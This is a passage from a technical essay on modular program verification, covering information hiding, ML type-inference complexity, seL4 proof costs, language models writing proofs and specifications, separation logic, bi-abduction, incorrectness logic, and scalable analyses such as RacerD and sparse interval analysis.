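Hiding a decision also reduces what an analyst has to know. To understand the output module in the step-by-step design, an analyst must know something about input, rotation and sorting, and Parnas judged that people could understand such a system only as a whole. A hidden decision drops out of the interference equations for all the other parts. If a proof about the output module relies only on the contracts of the storage functions, it remains valid after any rewrite of the storage module that still meets those contracts. Parnas's case rests more on argument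 than measurement, since he called his judgement about comprehensibility subjective and a good programmer could have written the whole program in a week or two.

He also found a mistake in his own design. The rotation module's description specified the order of the rotations. The other modules didn't need this, and it ruled out a version that produced the rotations in alphabetical order from the start.

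Parnas noted that the two designs might produce identical machine code. The boundaries are in the source code and may disappear from the compiled program. A trained neural network comes only in the form that runs, with no equivalent text to show where its boundaries might be.

### An interface larger than the code

An interface saves work only if it is smaller than what it hides. In the programming language ML, a type can be much larger than the code it describes. The compiler works out types without help from the programmer, and in the following program the types double in size with every line.

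```
let x0 = fun z -> z
let x1 = (x0, x0)
let x2 = (x1, x1)
let x3 = (x2, x2)
```

`x0` is a function that returns its argument unchanged, so it has type a → a, where a can be any type. `x1` is a pair of copies of `x0`. ML lets each copy work on a different type, so the type of `x1` needs two type variables.

| Name | Inferred type | Type variables |
|---|---|---|
| `x0` | a → a | 1 |
| `x1` | (a → a) × (b → b) | 2 |
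| `x2` | ((a → a) × (b → b)) × ((c → c) × (d → d)) | 4 |
| `x3` | two copies of the type above, with fresh variables | 8 |

After 31 lines of code, the type of `x30` has 2<sup>30</sup> variables, over a billion. The 31-procedure example has the same number of calling contexts, also because each definition uses the previous one twice. If `x0` were a plain number, the compiler could store each level's type once and refer to it twice. Here the copies contain different variables, so the compiler can't share them.

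*Deciding ML Typability is Complete for Deterministic Exponential Time* (Mairson, 1990) describes a worse program, in which each function applies the previous one twice. Five such definitions double a type sixteen times. When Mairson tried it, the compiler ran for over two minutes and printed 173 pages of a single type before he stopped it.

Mairson proved that even deciding whether an ML program has a type takes exponential time in the worst case. He showed how to write an ML program that has a type if and only if a given exponential-time computation accepts its input. Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn (1990), in *ML Typability is DEXTIME-Complete*, independently proved the same result by a different method.

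People had believed type inference was fast because, as Mairson acknowledges, it was fast in practice. The explosion requires a long chain of definitions, each of which works for any type and uses the one before it more than once. Inference takes time proportional to the length of the program if there are no definitions of this kind. Otherwise, the known upper bound is exponential in how deeply they nest, but ordinary code seldom nests them deeply. Written signatures also protect against the explosion, since programmers won't write out a type with a billion variables. Rust requires a full signature for every named function and infers types only inside the bodies.

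### The price of full contracts: seL4

A type signature takes seconds to write, but a contract that covers everything a program should do can take years. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

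The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for it. The rest is startup code. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

The proof divides along function boundaries, with preconditions and postconditions for each function. But around 80% of the properties the team proved are about preserving invariants, facts that must hold whenever the kernel isn't in the middle of an update. One invariant might be that every backward link in the scheduler's list points to the right item. Only a few functions use that list, but the team still had to show that no other pointer operation in the kernel could damage it.

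*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains a typical theorem from the project: if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (pointers to things that no longer exist), it still contains none after the kernel swaps the contents of two particular slots. The code changes only those two slots, but the precondition and postcondition in its contract cover the whole of memory.

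Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants about the seL4 kernel, most of them interrelated. Linking the abstract specification to a more detailed one took 8 person-years, and 80% of that went to invariants. This was roughly 6.4 of the 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. The invariants also have some benefits. For example, several invariants about how access rights relate to objects let the kernel confirm with one pointer comparison that a region of memory is safe to reuse.

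The effort needed to verify later changes depended on how many invariants they touched. For local optimisations, it was roughly proportional to the size of the change. A new system call that only bundled existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify, because the new code introduced new invariants and the team had to show that the entire kernel preserved them.

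The designers also avoided features that would have made the contracts unmanageable. For example, the kernel runs with interrupts mostly disabled. If it could pause halfway through an operation and let other activities run, the code before the pause would have to establish the preconditions of everything that might run next, and all of those activities would have to re-establish the preconditions of the code after the pause.

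### Language models as proof writers

Most of that work was writing proofs, and language models have become much better at it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked for code with a proof. Nine models, all now more than a year old, together solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 44% in Verus, two systems that find much of each proof automatically, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the steps. The best single model for each system solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

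*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model proved 51.67% of a set of 660 theorems from seL4 itself. The figure from He and colleagues was 77.6%, on a different set. People had already stated the theorems in both sets, so neither result covers the task of working out which invariants the kernel needs.

Tests on whole systems come closer to that task. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) required AI agents to write code and proofs for 43 multi-module projects with fixed interfaces and specifications. The best agent completed 27. The failures were concentrated in project-specific mathematical theories, protocol consistency, and invariants that span several modules. Agents tended to work on each specification separately when they needed a library of shared intermediate results. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), which uses specifications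 of 12 real systems, the best model proved 31 of 70 targets. The difficulty of the proofs depended substantially on which invariants were chosen and how they were split up. Invariants were also the hard part of verifying seL4.

The most impressive result so far had a lot of human guidance. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, including the time to build the framework. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel. A proof checker verifies it, so nobody has to read it. But the two researchers planned the approach in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

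The 102 days shouldn't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once and many hardware details that the seL4 team assumed away in 2009. But it doesn't show that the kernel ever finishes a request, which Klein and colleagues proved for seL4.

Models can also write the contracts cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.62 per program for generating specifications and checking the code against them. It also mentions that people spent five months on a different program, a parser for security certificates. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, and reports a 20- to 40-fold fall in cost, though this is the paper's own estimate.

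Proof checkers can confirm that code meets its contract, but not that the contract is the one people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) tested five models and found that their postconditions were correct much more often than they were complete, meaning strong enough to expose faulty code. For a sorting function, the postcondition "the list is in ascending order" is correct but incomplete, because faulty code that always returns an empty list also satisfies it.

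Preconditions can also be wrong. In *AuXSpec* (2026), experts reviewed 100 model-written specifications that had passed automatic checks and found ten errors. All ten were in the conditions on inputs, where the models tended to miss boundary cases. When a precondition fails to exclude a bad input, a modular check doesn't require callers to rule it out.

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes two faulty routines that passed the prover. One encoded data correctly for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and the other derived cryptographic keys with a transposition error. Defects like these show up only in weaker checks, such as comparing outputs with known answers, connecting the software to other implementations, or having a person read the contracts.

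## Separation logic: reasoning locally about shared memory

The seL4 team had to show that no pointer operation in the kernel could damage the scheduler's list. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a memory cell. Two pointers can hold the same address, which is called aliasing, and then a write through one changes what the program reads through the other. In principle, any procedure that writes through a pointer could therefore alter any cell in memory, so its contract would have to account for all of them.

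Most procedures use only a few memory cells. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 as an extension of Hoare's logic. It lets a verifier write a contract about only the cells a procedure uses and conclude, by a general rule, that the rest of memory stays the same.

### Why an ordinary "and" is not enough

For programs without pointers, Hoare's logic lets a verifier add any fact to both the precondition and the postcondition of a command that meets its contract, as long as the command doesn't change a variable in that fact. *Separation Logic*, Reynolds's 2002 survey, shows how pointers break this rule. Suppose a command writes 4 into the cell at address x. The command doesn't change the variable y, so the rule would let the verifier add "the cell at address y contains 3" to both conditions. But if x and y are the same address, that cell contains 4 after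 the command runs, and the added postcondition is false.

The verifier could rule out aliases explicitly, but the number of conditions grows quickly. Reynolds's example is a program that reverses a linked list, a chain of cells in which each holds the address of the next, by reversing the links one at a time. Partway through there are two lists, one reversed and one not yet reversed, and the proof needs a condition that they share no cells. If the program must also leave a third list intact, the proof needs two more conditions, that the third list shares no cells with either of the others. Every pair of lists needs its own condition, so twenty lists would need 190.

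### Separating conjunction and the frame rule

Separation logic builds these conditions into a new kind of "and". The separating conjunction P ∗ Q, read "P and separately Q", is true of a piece of memory if that memory can be split into two parts that share no cells, with P true of one part and Q true of the other.

The assertion x ↦ 3 is true of a piece of memory with exactly one cell, at address x, containing 3. The assertion emp describes a piece of memory with no cells. The assertion x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3 describes two separate cells, so x and y must differ. The assertion x ↦ 3 ∗ x ↦ 3 is never true, because one cell can't be in both parts. If ∗ joins assertions about twenty lists, no further conditions are needed to ensure that the lists share no cells.

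Contracts also become stricter. {P} C {Q} now requires that C, started in memory that satisfies P, never tries to use a cell outside that memory, except for cells it allocates itself. The precondition therefore has to cover the code's footprint, the cells that it actually reads or writes. This makes the frame rule possible:

$$\frac{\{P\}\; C \;\{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\; C \;\{Q * R\}}$$

The rule's side condition is that C must not assign to any variable that appears in R. R is called the frame, after the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of describing an action's effects without listing everything that stays the same.

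The argument that the rule is valid starts by splitting any memory that satisfies P ∗ R into the part described by P and the part described by R. C's contract guarantees that it can run on the first part alone without accessing a missing cell. In the full memory, C does the same thing to the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Afterwards, Q is true of the first part and R is still true of the second. The side condition is necessary because R can mention variables as well as cells. If R is y ↦ 3 and C stores a different address in the variable y, R can become false even though the cell hasn't changed.

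The rule would shorten the contract in the seL4 theorem about swapping two slots, which covers the whole of memory:

$$\{a \mapsto m \,*\, b \mapsto n\}\;\; \text{swap}(a, b)\;\; \{a \mapsto n \,*\, b \mapsto m\}$$

By the frame rule, every other cell stays the same. This would not complete the proof that the kernel has no dangling pointers, since that invariant relates pointers in one part of memory to cells in another. Someone would still have to argue that the swap moves pointers without removing anything they point to.

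### Disposing of a list

Calcagno and colleagues use a procedure that frees every cell of a linked list, returning the memory for reuse. Let list(x) describe a list that starts at x and ends in null, ignoring any data in the cells. If x is null, list(x) means emp. Otherwise it means x ↦ t ∗ list(t) for some t, that is, one cell and, separately, the rest of the list. The contract is:

$$\{\text{list}(x)\}\;\; \text{dispose\_list}(x)\;\; \{\text{emp}\}$$

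A recursive version of the procedure illustrates the frame rule. The comments describe the memory after each line when the list isn't empty.

```
function dispose_list(x):      # list(x)
    if x != null:              # x ↦ t ∗ list(t), for some t
        t := x.next            # x ↦ t ∗ list(t)
        dispose_list(t)        # x ↦ t
        free(x)                # emp
```

At the inner call, the verifier applies the procedure's own contract to the rest of the list, which turns list(t) into emp. The first cell, x ↦ t, is the frame, so it still exists when the last line frees it. Without the frame rule, the contract would need an extra clause to rule out changes to cells outside the list. O'Hearn makes the same point about a procedure that deletes a tree in a 2019 review also titled *Separation Logic*.

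A caller with two separate lists can use the same contract. Before the call, list(x) ∗ list(y) holds, and afterwards list(y) holds. If the two lists share their last few cells, list(x) ∗ list(y) is false, so we can't conclude that list(y) holds after the call. It wouldn't hold, because disposing of the first list would destroy the end of the second.

The frame rule helps less when structures overlap harmlessly. Reynolds describes a procedure that copies a tree by copying its left branch and then its right. The procedure also works when the branches share cells, because it only reads the original. But the verifier can't put ∗ between overlapping branches, so the right branch can't be the frame while the procedure copies the left one. A contract that promises only an intact left branch and a separate copy would allow the procedure to damage the right branch. Reynolds strengthens the contract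 so that anything true of the original memory remains true.

Separation logic also extends to threads. If two threads start with separate pieces of memory, a verifier can check each on its own and join the results with ∗. A thread can also hand a cell to another thread, along with the right to use it, much as a Rust function can pass ownership of a value to another function. According to O'Hearn, researchers have used Iris, a descendant of separation logic, to provide a foundation for Rust's type system.

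### Bi-abduction

Early tools based on separation logic needed people to supply the preconditions. Before writing Abductor, Calcagno and colleagues built SpaceInvader, which could check pointer use in device drivers of up to 10,000 lines, but they had to study a program for days or weeks before running the tool on it. In an interview in Meta Research's *POPL 2019 Most Influential Paper Award* (2019), three of them recalled one of the group asking what stopped them from analysing a million lines. O'Hearn answered that they needed a compositional version.

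Their method starts with no precondition and tries to prove the procedure safe. When the proof needs memory that the analyser hasn't established, the analyser adds that memory to the precondition and continues. The philosopher Charles Peirce used the term abduction for this kind of inference, which finds a hypothesis that would explain or support something.

At a procedure call, let A describe the memory that the analyser has established so far, and let G be the precondition of the procedure being called. The analyser looks for M and F such that

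$$A * M \vdash G * F$$

where ⊢ means "implies". M is the missing memory, which goes into the caller's precondition. F is the memory that the call doesn't need, which the frame rule carries past the call unchanged. Finding both at once is bi-abduction. Some solutions are useless, since a contradictory M implies anything. The analyser tries to find an M that adds just enough.

In their example, a procedure `merge` joins two lists, and the analyser already has its summary, {list(x) ∗ list(y)} merge(x, y) {list(x)}. The procedure to analyse is:

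```
function start(y):
    x := new_cell(null)
    z := new_cell(null)
    merge(x, y)
    merge(x, z)
    return x
```

| Call | Established (A) | Needed (G) | Missing (M) | Untouched (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `merge(x, y)` | x ↦ null ∗ z ↦ null | list(x) ∗ list(y) | list(y) | z ↦ null |
| `merge(x, z)` | list(x) ∗ z ↦ null | list(x) ∗ list(z) | emp | emp |

The first two lines create two cells, each a list of length one. The first call also requires a list at y, which the procedure never created, so the analyser adds list(y) to the precondition. It sets aside the cell at z during the call and puts it back afterwards. The state then matches the second call's precondition exactly. The analyser therefore derives the contract {list(y)} start(y) {list(result)} without examining any caller of `start`.

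If `dispose_list` used a loop, the analyser would find on the first pass that the procedure needs one cell, on the second that it needs two, and so on forever. To avoid this, the analyser replaces two linked cells with a list segment of any length. This is a guess, though a reasonable one, because few programs work on lists of length two and three but fail on lists of length four. The analyser then runs a sound analysis of the procedure from each guessed precondition and discards any precondition that fails.

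Calcagno and colleagues tried this on 13 small list programs and got a safe precondition for 12. The other program merges two sorted lists and can stop before the end of one, depending on the numbers stored in the lists. The tool didn't track those numbers, so it proposed preconditions in which one list could end in an invalid address. All 30 candidates failed the check.

The analyser also ignores some possible aliases. Suppose it has established x ↦ 3 and needs y ↦ 3. Either there is a second cell at y, or x and y are the same address and nothing is missing. According to the 2009 version of the paper, the algorithm considers only the first possibility, because considering both for every pair of pointers would produce too many cases. The resulting contract is true, but it doesn't cover calls in which the two pointers are aliases.

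### Abductor on Linux and other programs

Calcagno and colleagues ran their prototype, Abductor, on 13 large open-source programs, with a limit of one second per procedure. Four of them are shown here.

| Program | Lines compiled | Procedures | With a consistent specification | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 2.6.30 | 3,032,000 | 143,768 | 60.0% | 9,617 s |
| Gimp 2.4.6 (image editor) | 705,000 | 16,087 | 53.6% | 8,422 s |
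| OpenSSL 0.9.8g | 224,000 | 4,982 | 67.3% | 1,450 s |
| Bind 9.5.0 (name server) | 167,000 | 4,384 | 39.7% | 1,196 s |

The Linux run took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Earlier analyses of comparable detail had handled programs of up to about 10,000 lines. Gimp took nearly as long as Linux with less than a quarter of the code, because each of its procedures took about half a second to analyze on average, compared with 0.07 seconds in Linux.

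A specification is a contract that the tool inferred, and it is consistent if its precondition doesn't contradict itself. A precondition such as x ↦ 1 ∗ x ↦ 2 is never true, so a contract that starts from it holds for any procedure and is useless. A consistent specification means Abductor has proved that, when the precondition holds, the procedure makes no pointer errors, such as reading through a null pointer or freeing the same cell twice. It doesn't establish that any caller meets the precondition, that the precondition covers every situation the programmer had in mind, or that the procedure finishes or does what it was meant to do. So the experiment didn't show that 60% of Linux is free of pointer errors. For most of the remaining procedures, the tool failed to find a useful specification; it timed out on only a very small percentage.

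The proofs also depend on a simplified model of C, and the paper lists where the model departs from real programs:

- Abductor ignores concurrency, so another thread could change memory in the middle of a procedure.
- It assumes that unknown library procedures have no side effects on memory, and nobody had time to check them all.
- When a program calls a procedure through a stored address (a code pointer), Abductor treats the callee as unknown and in effect assumes that its footprint is separate from the current procedure's.
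- It handles arrays and pointer arithmetic imprecisely.

The imprecision about arrays can cause Abductor to miss specifications, but the paper describes this treatment of arrays as sound for proving pointer safety. If one of the other assumptions is false, a specification that Abductor has "proved" may be wrong.

Calcagno and colleagues write that "there is no deep reason for our scalability", except perhaps that the tool searches for small specifications. It also helped that the time limit kept one difficult procedure from delaying the others, and that the tool could analyse each file without loading the rest of the program. The Linux analysis ran four times as fast on an 8-core machine as on a single core.

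Small specifications are possible only if procedures have small footprints, which depends on how people write software. The researchers found that only 18 of the 1,654 procedures in Cyrus imapd, a mail server, had preconditions with complex data structures. One of the 18 frees a list in which each item has its own inner list. It frees the inner lists by calling another procedure, whose specification mentions only an inner list. By the frame rule, the call leaves the outer list unchanged, so the second procedure's specification stays the same however complex the surrounding structure is.

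### What the Firewire driver lost

A smaller test allows comparison with whole-program analysis. SpaceInvader had already analysed a Windows driver for Firewire, a type of cable connection, with about 10,000 lines and 121 procedures. Its developers wrote extra code that imitated the rest of the system by calling the driver's main procedures with suitable data. Using this code, SpaceInvader found faults in the driver and, once the developers had fixed them, proved that the driver made no pointer errors.

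Abductor analysed the same driver without the extra code. It found consistent specifications for all 121 procedures. Many of these had to fit together, since a useless specification for one procedure could have blocked the analysis of its callers. Abductor also found that the code uses certain lower-level drivers only for some parameter values. People had missed this, and their preconditions normally required those drivers to be in memory at all times.

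However, the specification for the procedure that handles device removal was too narrow. Its precondition excluded many paths through the code and wouldn't have fitted the calls in the extra code. Calcagno and colleagues therefore don't claim to have verified the driver as thoroughly as SpaceInvader did. They think a richer abstraction might have helped, but they aren't surprised that a tool loses precision when it can't see the context in which a procedure runs. They recall in the Meta Research interview that some specialists complained about the lost precision. They propose mixing methods, for example by running a compositional analysis first and then a top-down pass over the parts that need more precision.

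### Proving that a bug is real

When Abductor fails to find a specification, the procedure may have a bug, or the analysis may be too coarse. In Cyrus imapd, the tool reported 84 possible memory leaks (cells that a program can no longer reach but has never freed) among the procedures it couldn't verify. The researchers inspected these quickly and found that 19 were clearly real and 26 were false, but they couldn't easily classify the other 39.

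Tools that look for bugs have a different aim from tools that prove safety, and O'Hearn proposed incorrectness logic for them in 2020. It reverses the meaning of a contract. If reach(C, P) is the set of states that C can end in after starting from a state in P, the two kinds of triple are:

$$\{P\}\; C \;\{Q\}: \quad \text{reach}(C, P) \subseteq Q$$

$$[P]\; C \;[Q]: \quad Q \subseteq \text{reach}(C, P)$$

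A Hoare triple overestimates what the program can do, so it can prove that an error never happens. An incorrectness triple underestimates it, so the program can reach every state in Q, and any error in Q is real. In the earlier program that sets x to either 1 or 9, the range 1 to 9 caused a false alarm about division by x − 5. That range isn't a valid Q in incorrectness logic because it includes 5, which x never equals. The sets {1}, {9} and {1, 9} are all valid.

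Since {1} alone is valid, an analyser can drop paths whenever a summary grows too large, but finding no errors then doesn't prove that the program has none. An analyser that proves safety can't drop paths, because a dropped path might contain an error. It has to merge paths instead, which causes false alarms.

Incorrectness separation logic adds the frame rule, so that summaries can again describe small footprints. The rule needs care when a program frees memory. If the contract for free(x) went from x ↦ 3 to emp, the frame rule would let us add x ↦ 3 to both sides. The precondition would then be x ↦ 3 ∗ x ↦ 3, which is never true, while the postcondition would be x ↦ 3, which can be true. The triple would mean that the program can reach a final state without having a starting state. The logic avoids this by recording in the postcondition that the program has freed the cell at x. That record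 and x ↦ 3 can't both hold in separate parts of memory, so adding x ↦ 3 makes the postcondition false too.

Pulse, a newer analyser within Infer, applies these ideas using bi-abduction and stored summaries. A research version, Pulse-X, distinguishes errors that can happen whatever the caller does from errors that depend on the caller, and reports only the first kind immediately. The taint analyser held back its report on `lookup` for the same reason. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) report in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* that Pulse-X found 41 bugs in OpenSSL, 15 of them previously unknown. *Incorrectness Logic for Scalable Bug Detection* says the tool was in use at Meta.

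Pulse-X reported code that writes to newly allocated memory without checking that the allocation succeeded. An OpenSSL developer called the report a false positive, saying that the allocation procedure never returns if it fails. The logic's guarantee against false alarms depends on the accuracy of the analyser's summaries of the procedures involved.

*Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the logic that identifies the starting states that lead to an error, so a programmer can see what a caller must avoid. *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) combines proofs of correctness and incorrectness in one system, so a tool doesn't need a separate logic for each. Researchers already knew that incorrectness separation logic proves only true triples. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (Lee and Nakazawa, 2025) showed that it can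 prove every true triple, if its assertions may list infinitely many alternatives and the verifier can always determine whether one assertion implies another.

The largest recent test was a search for programs that never finish. In *Non-Termination Proving*, Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025) extended Pulse into a tool called Pulse<sup>∞</sup>, which looks for an abstract state that the program keeps returning to.

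```
x := 1
y := 0
while x != 0:
    y := y + 1
```

Here the exact state never repeats, because y keeps growing, but the description "x is 1" is true on every pass. The tool discards y because it has no effect on whether the loop continues. It also has to show that real runs return to the same description, since an overestimate of the possible states might seem to repeat even in a loop that ends. It does this with a variant of incorrectness logic.

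The frame rule helps detect procedures that call each other forever. In one of the paper's examples, `f` allocates a new cell and calls `g`, which can call `h`, which calls `f` again with the original arguments. Memory grows each time, so the whole state never repeats. But the new cells are outside the memory that these procedures' preconditions describe, so Pulse<sup>∞</sup> can treat them as part of the frame and detect that the same call has repeated.

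By default, the tool follows each loop for three passes. In the paper's benchmarks, this was enough to find 14 of the 15 bugs found with twenty passes. On OpenSSL, three passes took 1 minute 26 seconds and produced 12 alerts, while twenty took 2 minutes 37 seconds and produced 27.

Vanegue and colleagues ran Pulse<sup>∞</sup> on more than 100 million lines of C, C++ and Hack, including the Linux kernel and code at Bloomberg and Meta. They found more than 30 previously unknown bugs, but also 203 false positives, or roughly six for each new bug. The logic rules out false positives, so these must arise where the tool's model differs from the logic or from the real program.

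## Where programs resist division, and analyses that scale without it

Procedure summaries, contracts and the frame rule all save work by letting an analyser examine one part of a program at a time. But many common language features make it hard to examine a part separately, and some whole-program analyses handle a million lines, so modularity alone does not explain why program analysis scales.

### Calls to unknown code

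To analyse a call, a tool has to identify which code the call runs. This can be unclear when the program calls through a function pointer, a variable that holds a function's address. A virtual call picks a method according to an object's type at run time, so a new type in another file can change what the call does. With reflection, the program builds a method's name as text while it runs, then calls that method. A callback is a function that a program passes to a library, which calls it later. The program and the library then depend on each other, so an analyser can't simply do the callees first.

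One unknown call is enough to lose information:

```
private hits := 4
private misses := 4

function report(callback):
    callback(address of hits)
    return 100 / hits + 100 / misses
```

Here `private` means that other files can't refer to the variable by name. Suppose the file contains no other code. If `callback` only prints a number, both divisions are safe. But the caller chooses `callback`, which might store 0 in `hits`. An analyser given only this file has to discard the range of `hits` and warn about the first division. The loss is permanent, because `callback` could keep the address and let other code change `hits` at any later time.

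The range of `misses` still holds, because no other file has its name or address. In *PIP*, Krogstie, Själander and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to work out where the pointers in a single C file may point. A variable escapes if other files can name it, or if its address is passed to an outside function, returned from a function that outside code can call, or stored in memory that has escaped. A pointer that comes from outside may point to anything that has escaped or that another file defines, but not to `misses`. The result is sound for every program that could include the file. The analysis uses Cousot and Cousot's method of assuming the worst, but its worst case is less drastic than theirs.

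Krogstie and colleagues tested the method on 3,659 files from 13 programs and found that 51% of pointers might point outside their own file. The analysis still helped determine whether two instructions might access the same memory, which compilers often need to know. Adding it to the basic check in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, reduced the number of "maybe" answers by 40% on average.

Worst-case assumptions can also take a lot of computation. If a file has 1,000 pointers of unknown origin and 1,000 escaped variables, a solver that lists every pair stores a million of them. The new solver instead marks each pointer as "from outside" and each variable as "escaped", which takes 2,000 marks. This made it 15 times faster than the pair-listing versions, even when the researchers picked the best of those for each file. With one more refinement, the average time was 1.1 milliseconds per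 file.

An analyser can avoid assuming the worst about a library by analysing the library too, but the library can be large. Kulkarni, Mangal and colleagues (2016) report in *Accelerating Program Analyses by Cross-Program Training* that even a fairly imprecise pointer analysis of a Java program that only prints "Hello World" has to cover more than 3,000 library classes. They explain that summaries valid for every caller are hard to design for realistic languages, so many tools analyse the library again for each program.

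Their own tool, Polymer, reuses results from programs it has already analysed. Suppose, in an earlier program, reaching library method L1 led to L2 and L3 and finally to L4, and only L4 called back into the program. Polymer stores the shortcut "if L1 is reachable, so is L4" and drops the steps in between. Before using the shortcut on a new program, it checks whether L2 or L3 connects directly to that program's code. If so, it analyses that part of the library again. On ten programs of 208,000 to 419,000 lines, Polymer made one analysis 2.6 times faster on average and another 5.2 times faster.

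### Cycles and threads

Procedures that call each other in a cycle are another obstacle, because a bottom-up analyser has to solve them together. *Design and Implementation of Sparse Global Analyses for C-like Languages* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2012) reports the size of the largest such group in two text editors: 1,668 of 2,770 procedures in Vim, and 1,554 of 3,388 in Emacs. Some of these cycles may not be real, because the paper's tool overestimates which functions a pointer can call, but an analyser has to allow for them.

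Threads are difficult because one thread can act between any two steps of another. Two threads of n instructions each can interleave in

$$\binom{2n}{n} = \frac{(2n)!}{n!\,n!}$$

different ways. For n = 40, a tool that checked a billion interleavings a second would need more than 3.4 million years, as Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) calculate in *RacerD*.

RacerD is Infer's analysis for data races. Its developers started in early 2016, aiming to prove that programs have no data races, and expected a proof of concept to take about two years. Late that year, Facebook engineers who were converting part of the Android News Feed to use several threads asked for help. They needed to find many races quickly, and they couldn't first go through thousands of lines noting which lock (a token that only one thread can hold at a time) protects which data. The developers gave up the goal of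 proving that programs have no races and built a tool that reports likely ones.

RacerD doesn't explore interleavings. Its summary of a method lists the method's memory accesses and records whether each happens under a lock and whether it happens on the app's main thread. RacerD then compares the summaries in pairs. In an example based on Facebook's code, these methods share a counter:

| Method | Access | On the main thread | Holds the lock |
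|---|---|---|---|
| A | write | yes | yes |
| B | read | yes | no |
| C | read | no | yes |
| D | write | no | yes |

A and B can't overlap because both run on the main thread, and A and C can't overlap because both need the lock. B and C can overlap, but they only read the counter, so the class is safe until a programmer adds D. D can write to the counter while B reads it, and RacerD reports that race.

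RacerD compares two memory accesses only when the code uses the same expression for both. It can therefore miss a race when two differently named pointers refer to the same object, so it can't prove that a program has no races. Blackshear and colleagues accepted this because precise alias analysis is hard even without threads. In just over a year, Facebook's programmers fixed more than 2,500 of the reported problems before the code reached production. During the last year of that period, RacerD's developers heard of only three races that it had missed, all because of bugs in the tool that they have since fixed. The true number could be higher, since races are hard to reproduce and trace.

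### A million lines in a second

RacerD's developers kept the analysis modular and gave up on proof. Other researchers have analysed whole programs and saved work in other ways. *Ultra-fast Aliasing Analysis using CLA* (Heintze and Tardieu, 2001) describes a tool for programmers at Lucent, a telecommunications company. When these programmers changed a variable to hold larger numbers, they also had to enlarge every other variable that might receive its value, or the program would truncate large numbers.

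```
y := x
z := y + 1
p := address of v
*p := z            # stores z in the cell that p points to
w := 1
```

If the variable x needs more storage, so do y, z and v, but not w. To find v, the tool must determine where p can point. In a large program, any file might assign a value to p, so the tool analyzes all the files together.

The tool saves time mainly by ignoring detail. It reduces each file to a list of assignments and ignores both their order and the calls through which values arrive. If a program has a million customer records, the tool treats their `name` fields as one variable. It keeps the assignments in indexed files and loads only the ones it needs. It works out what a pointer can reach only when necessary, by following the assignments. It then stores the answer for reuse and merges variables that form a cycle, since they all have the same possible targets.

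Heintze and Tardieu's pointer analysis typically took less than a second and about 10 megabytes of memory on an 800 MHz Pentium to analyze Lucent codebases of more than a million lines. They quote another researcher's then-recent remark that this kind of analysis didn't yet scale beyond 500,000 lines.

But the results were coarse. On a large codebase, the tool typically reported that changing one variable affected between 1,000 and 100,000 others. Because it ignored statement order and calling context, it often wrongly marked some central variable as affected, along with everything that depended on it. The tool therefore ranked the results by importance and let programmers exclude variables they knew to be irrelevant.

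### Sparse analysis

Oh and colleagues set out to solve a harder problem, finding the range of every variable in a whole C program while respecting the order of statements. A simple interval analyser keeps a range for every variable at every point and passes the full set from each statement to the next. Oh, Heo and colleagues, in *Global Sparse Analysis Framework*, a longer account of the same work, illustrate the waste with three statements:

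```
1:  x := 1
2:  y := 2
3:  y := x
```

Statement 2 doesn't involve x, but the analyser still carries the range of x through it. A sparse analysis sends that range directly from statement 1 to statement 3.

To do this, the analyser needs two sets for each point c in the program. The definition set D(c) contains the variables whose abstract values the statement at c can change. The use set U(c) contains the variables whose values the analyser needs in order to work out those changes. Point n depends on point m for a variable v if

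$$v \in D(m) \cap U(n)$$

and some path leads from m to n without passing another point that has v in its definition set. Here x is in D(1) and U(3) but not in D(2), so statement 3 depends on statement 1 for x. The analyser solves the same equations as before, except that each point receives only the values it depends on. Oh and colleagues proved that no precision is lost: wherever a statement defines a variable, the sparse analysis finds the same value for it as the original.

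Pointers complicate this because a statement such as `*p := 2` defines whatever p can point to, and that isn't known yet. The tool therefore first runs a rough analysis that ignores statement order, and uses the result to overestimate both sets. But overestimating the definition sets can block values that should get through.

```
1:  x := 1
2:  *p := 2
3:  y := x
```

Suppose p can really point only to w, but the rough analysis also includes x as a possible target. Then x is in the estimated D(2), so statement 3 no longer depends on statement 1 and never receives the value 1. To prevent this, the tool also puts every possible target of p into U(2), so the value of x goes to statement 2, passes through unchanged and continues to statement 3.

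The researchers tested the method on 16 C programs, with a limit of 24 hours. Without sparse propagation, their analyser finished a program of 64,000 lines but not one of 130,000. With it, the analyser finished all 16, including these four:

| Program | Lines | Procedures in largest call cycle | Locations changed per block | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim 6.0 | 227,000 | 1,668 | 180 | 6.6 hours |
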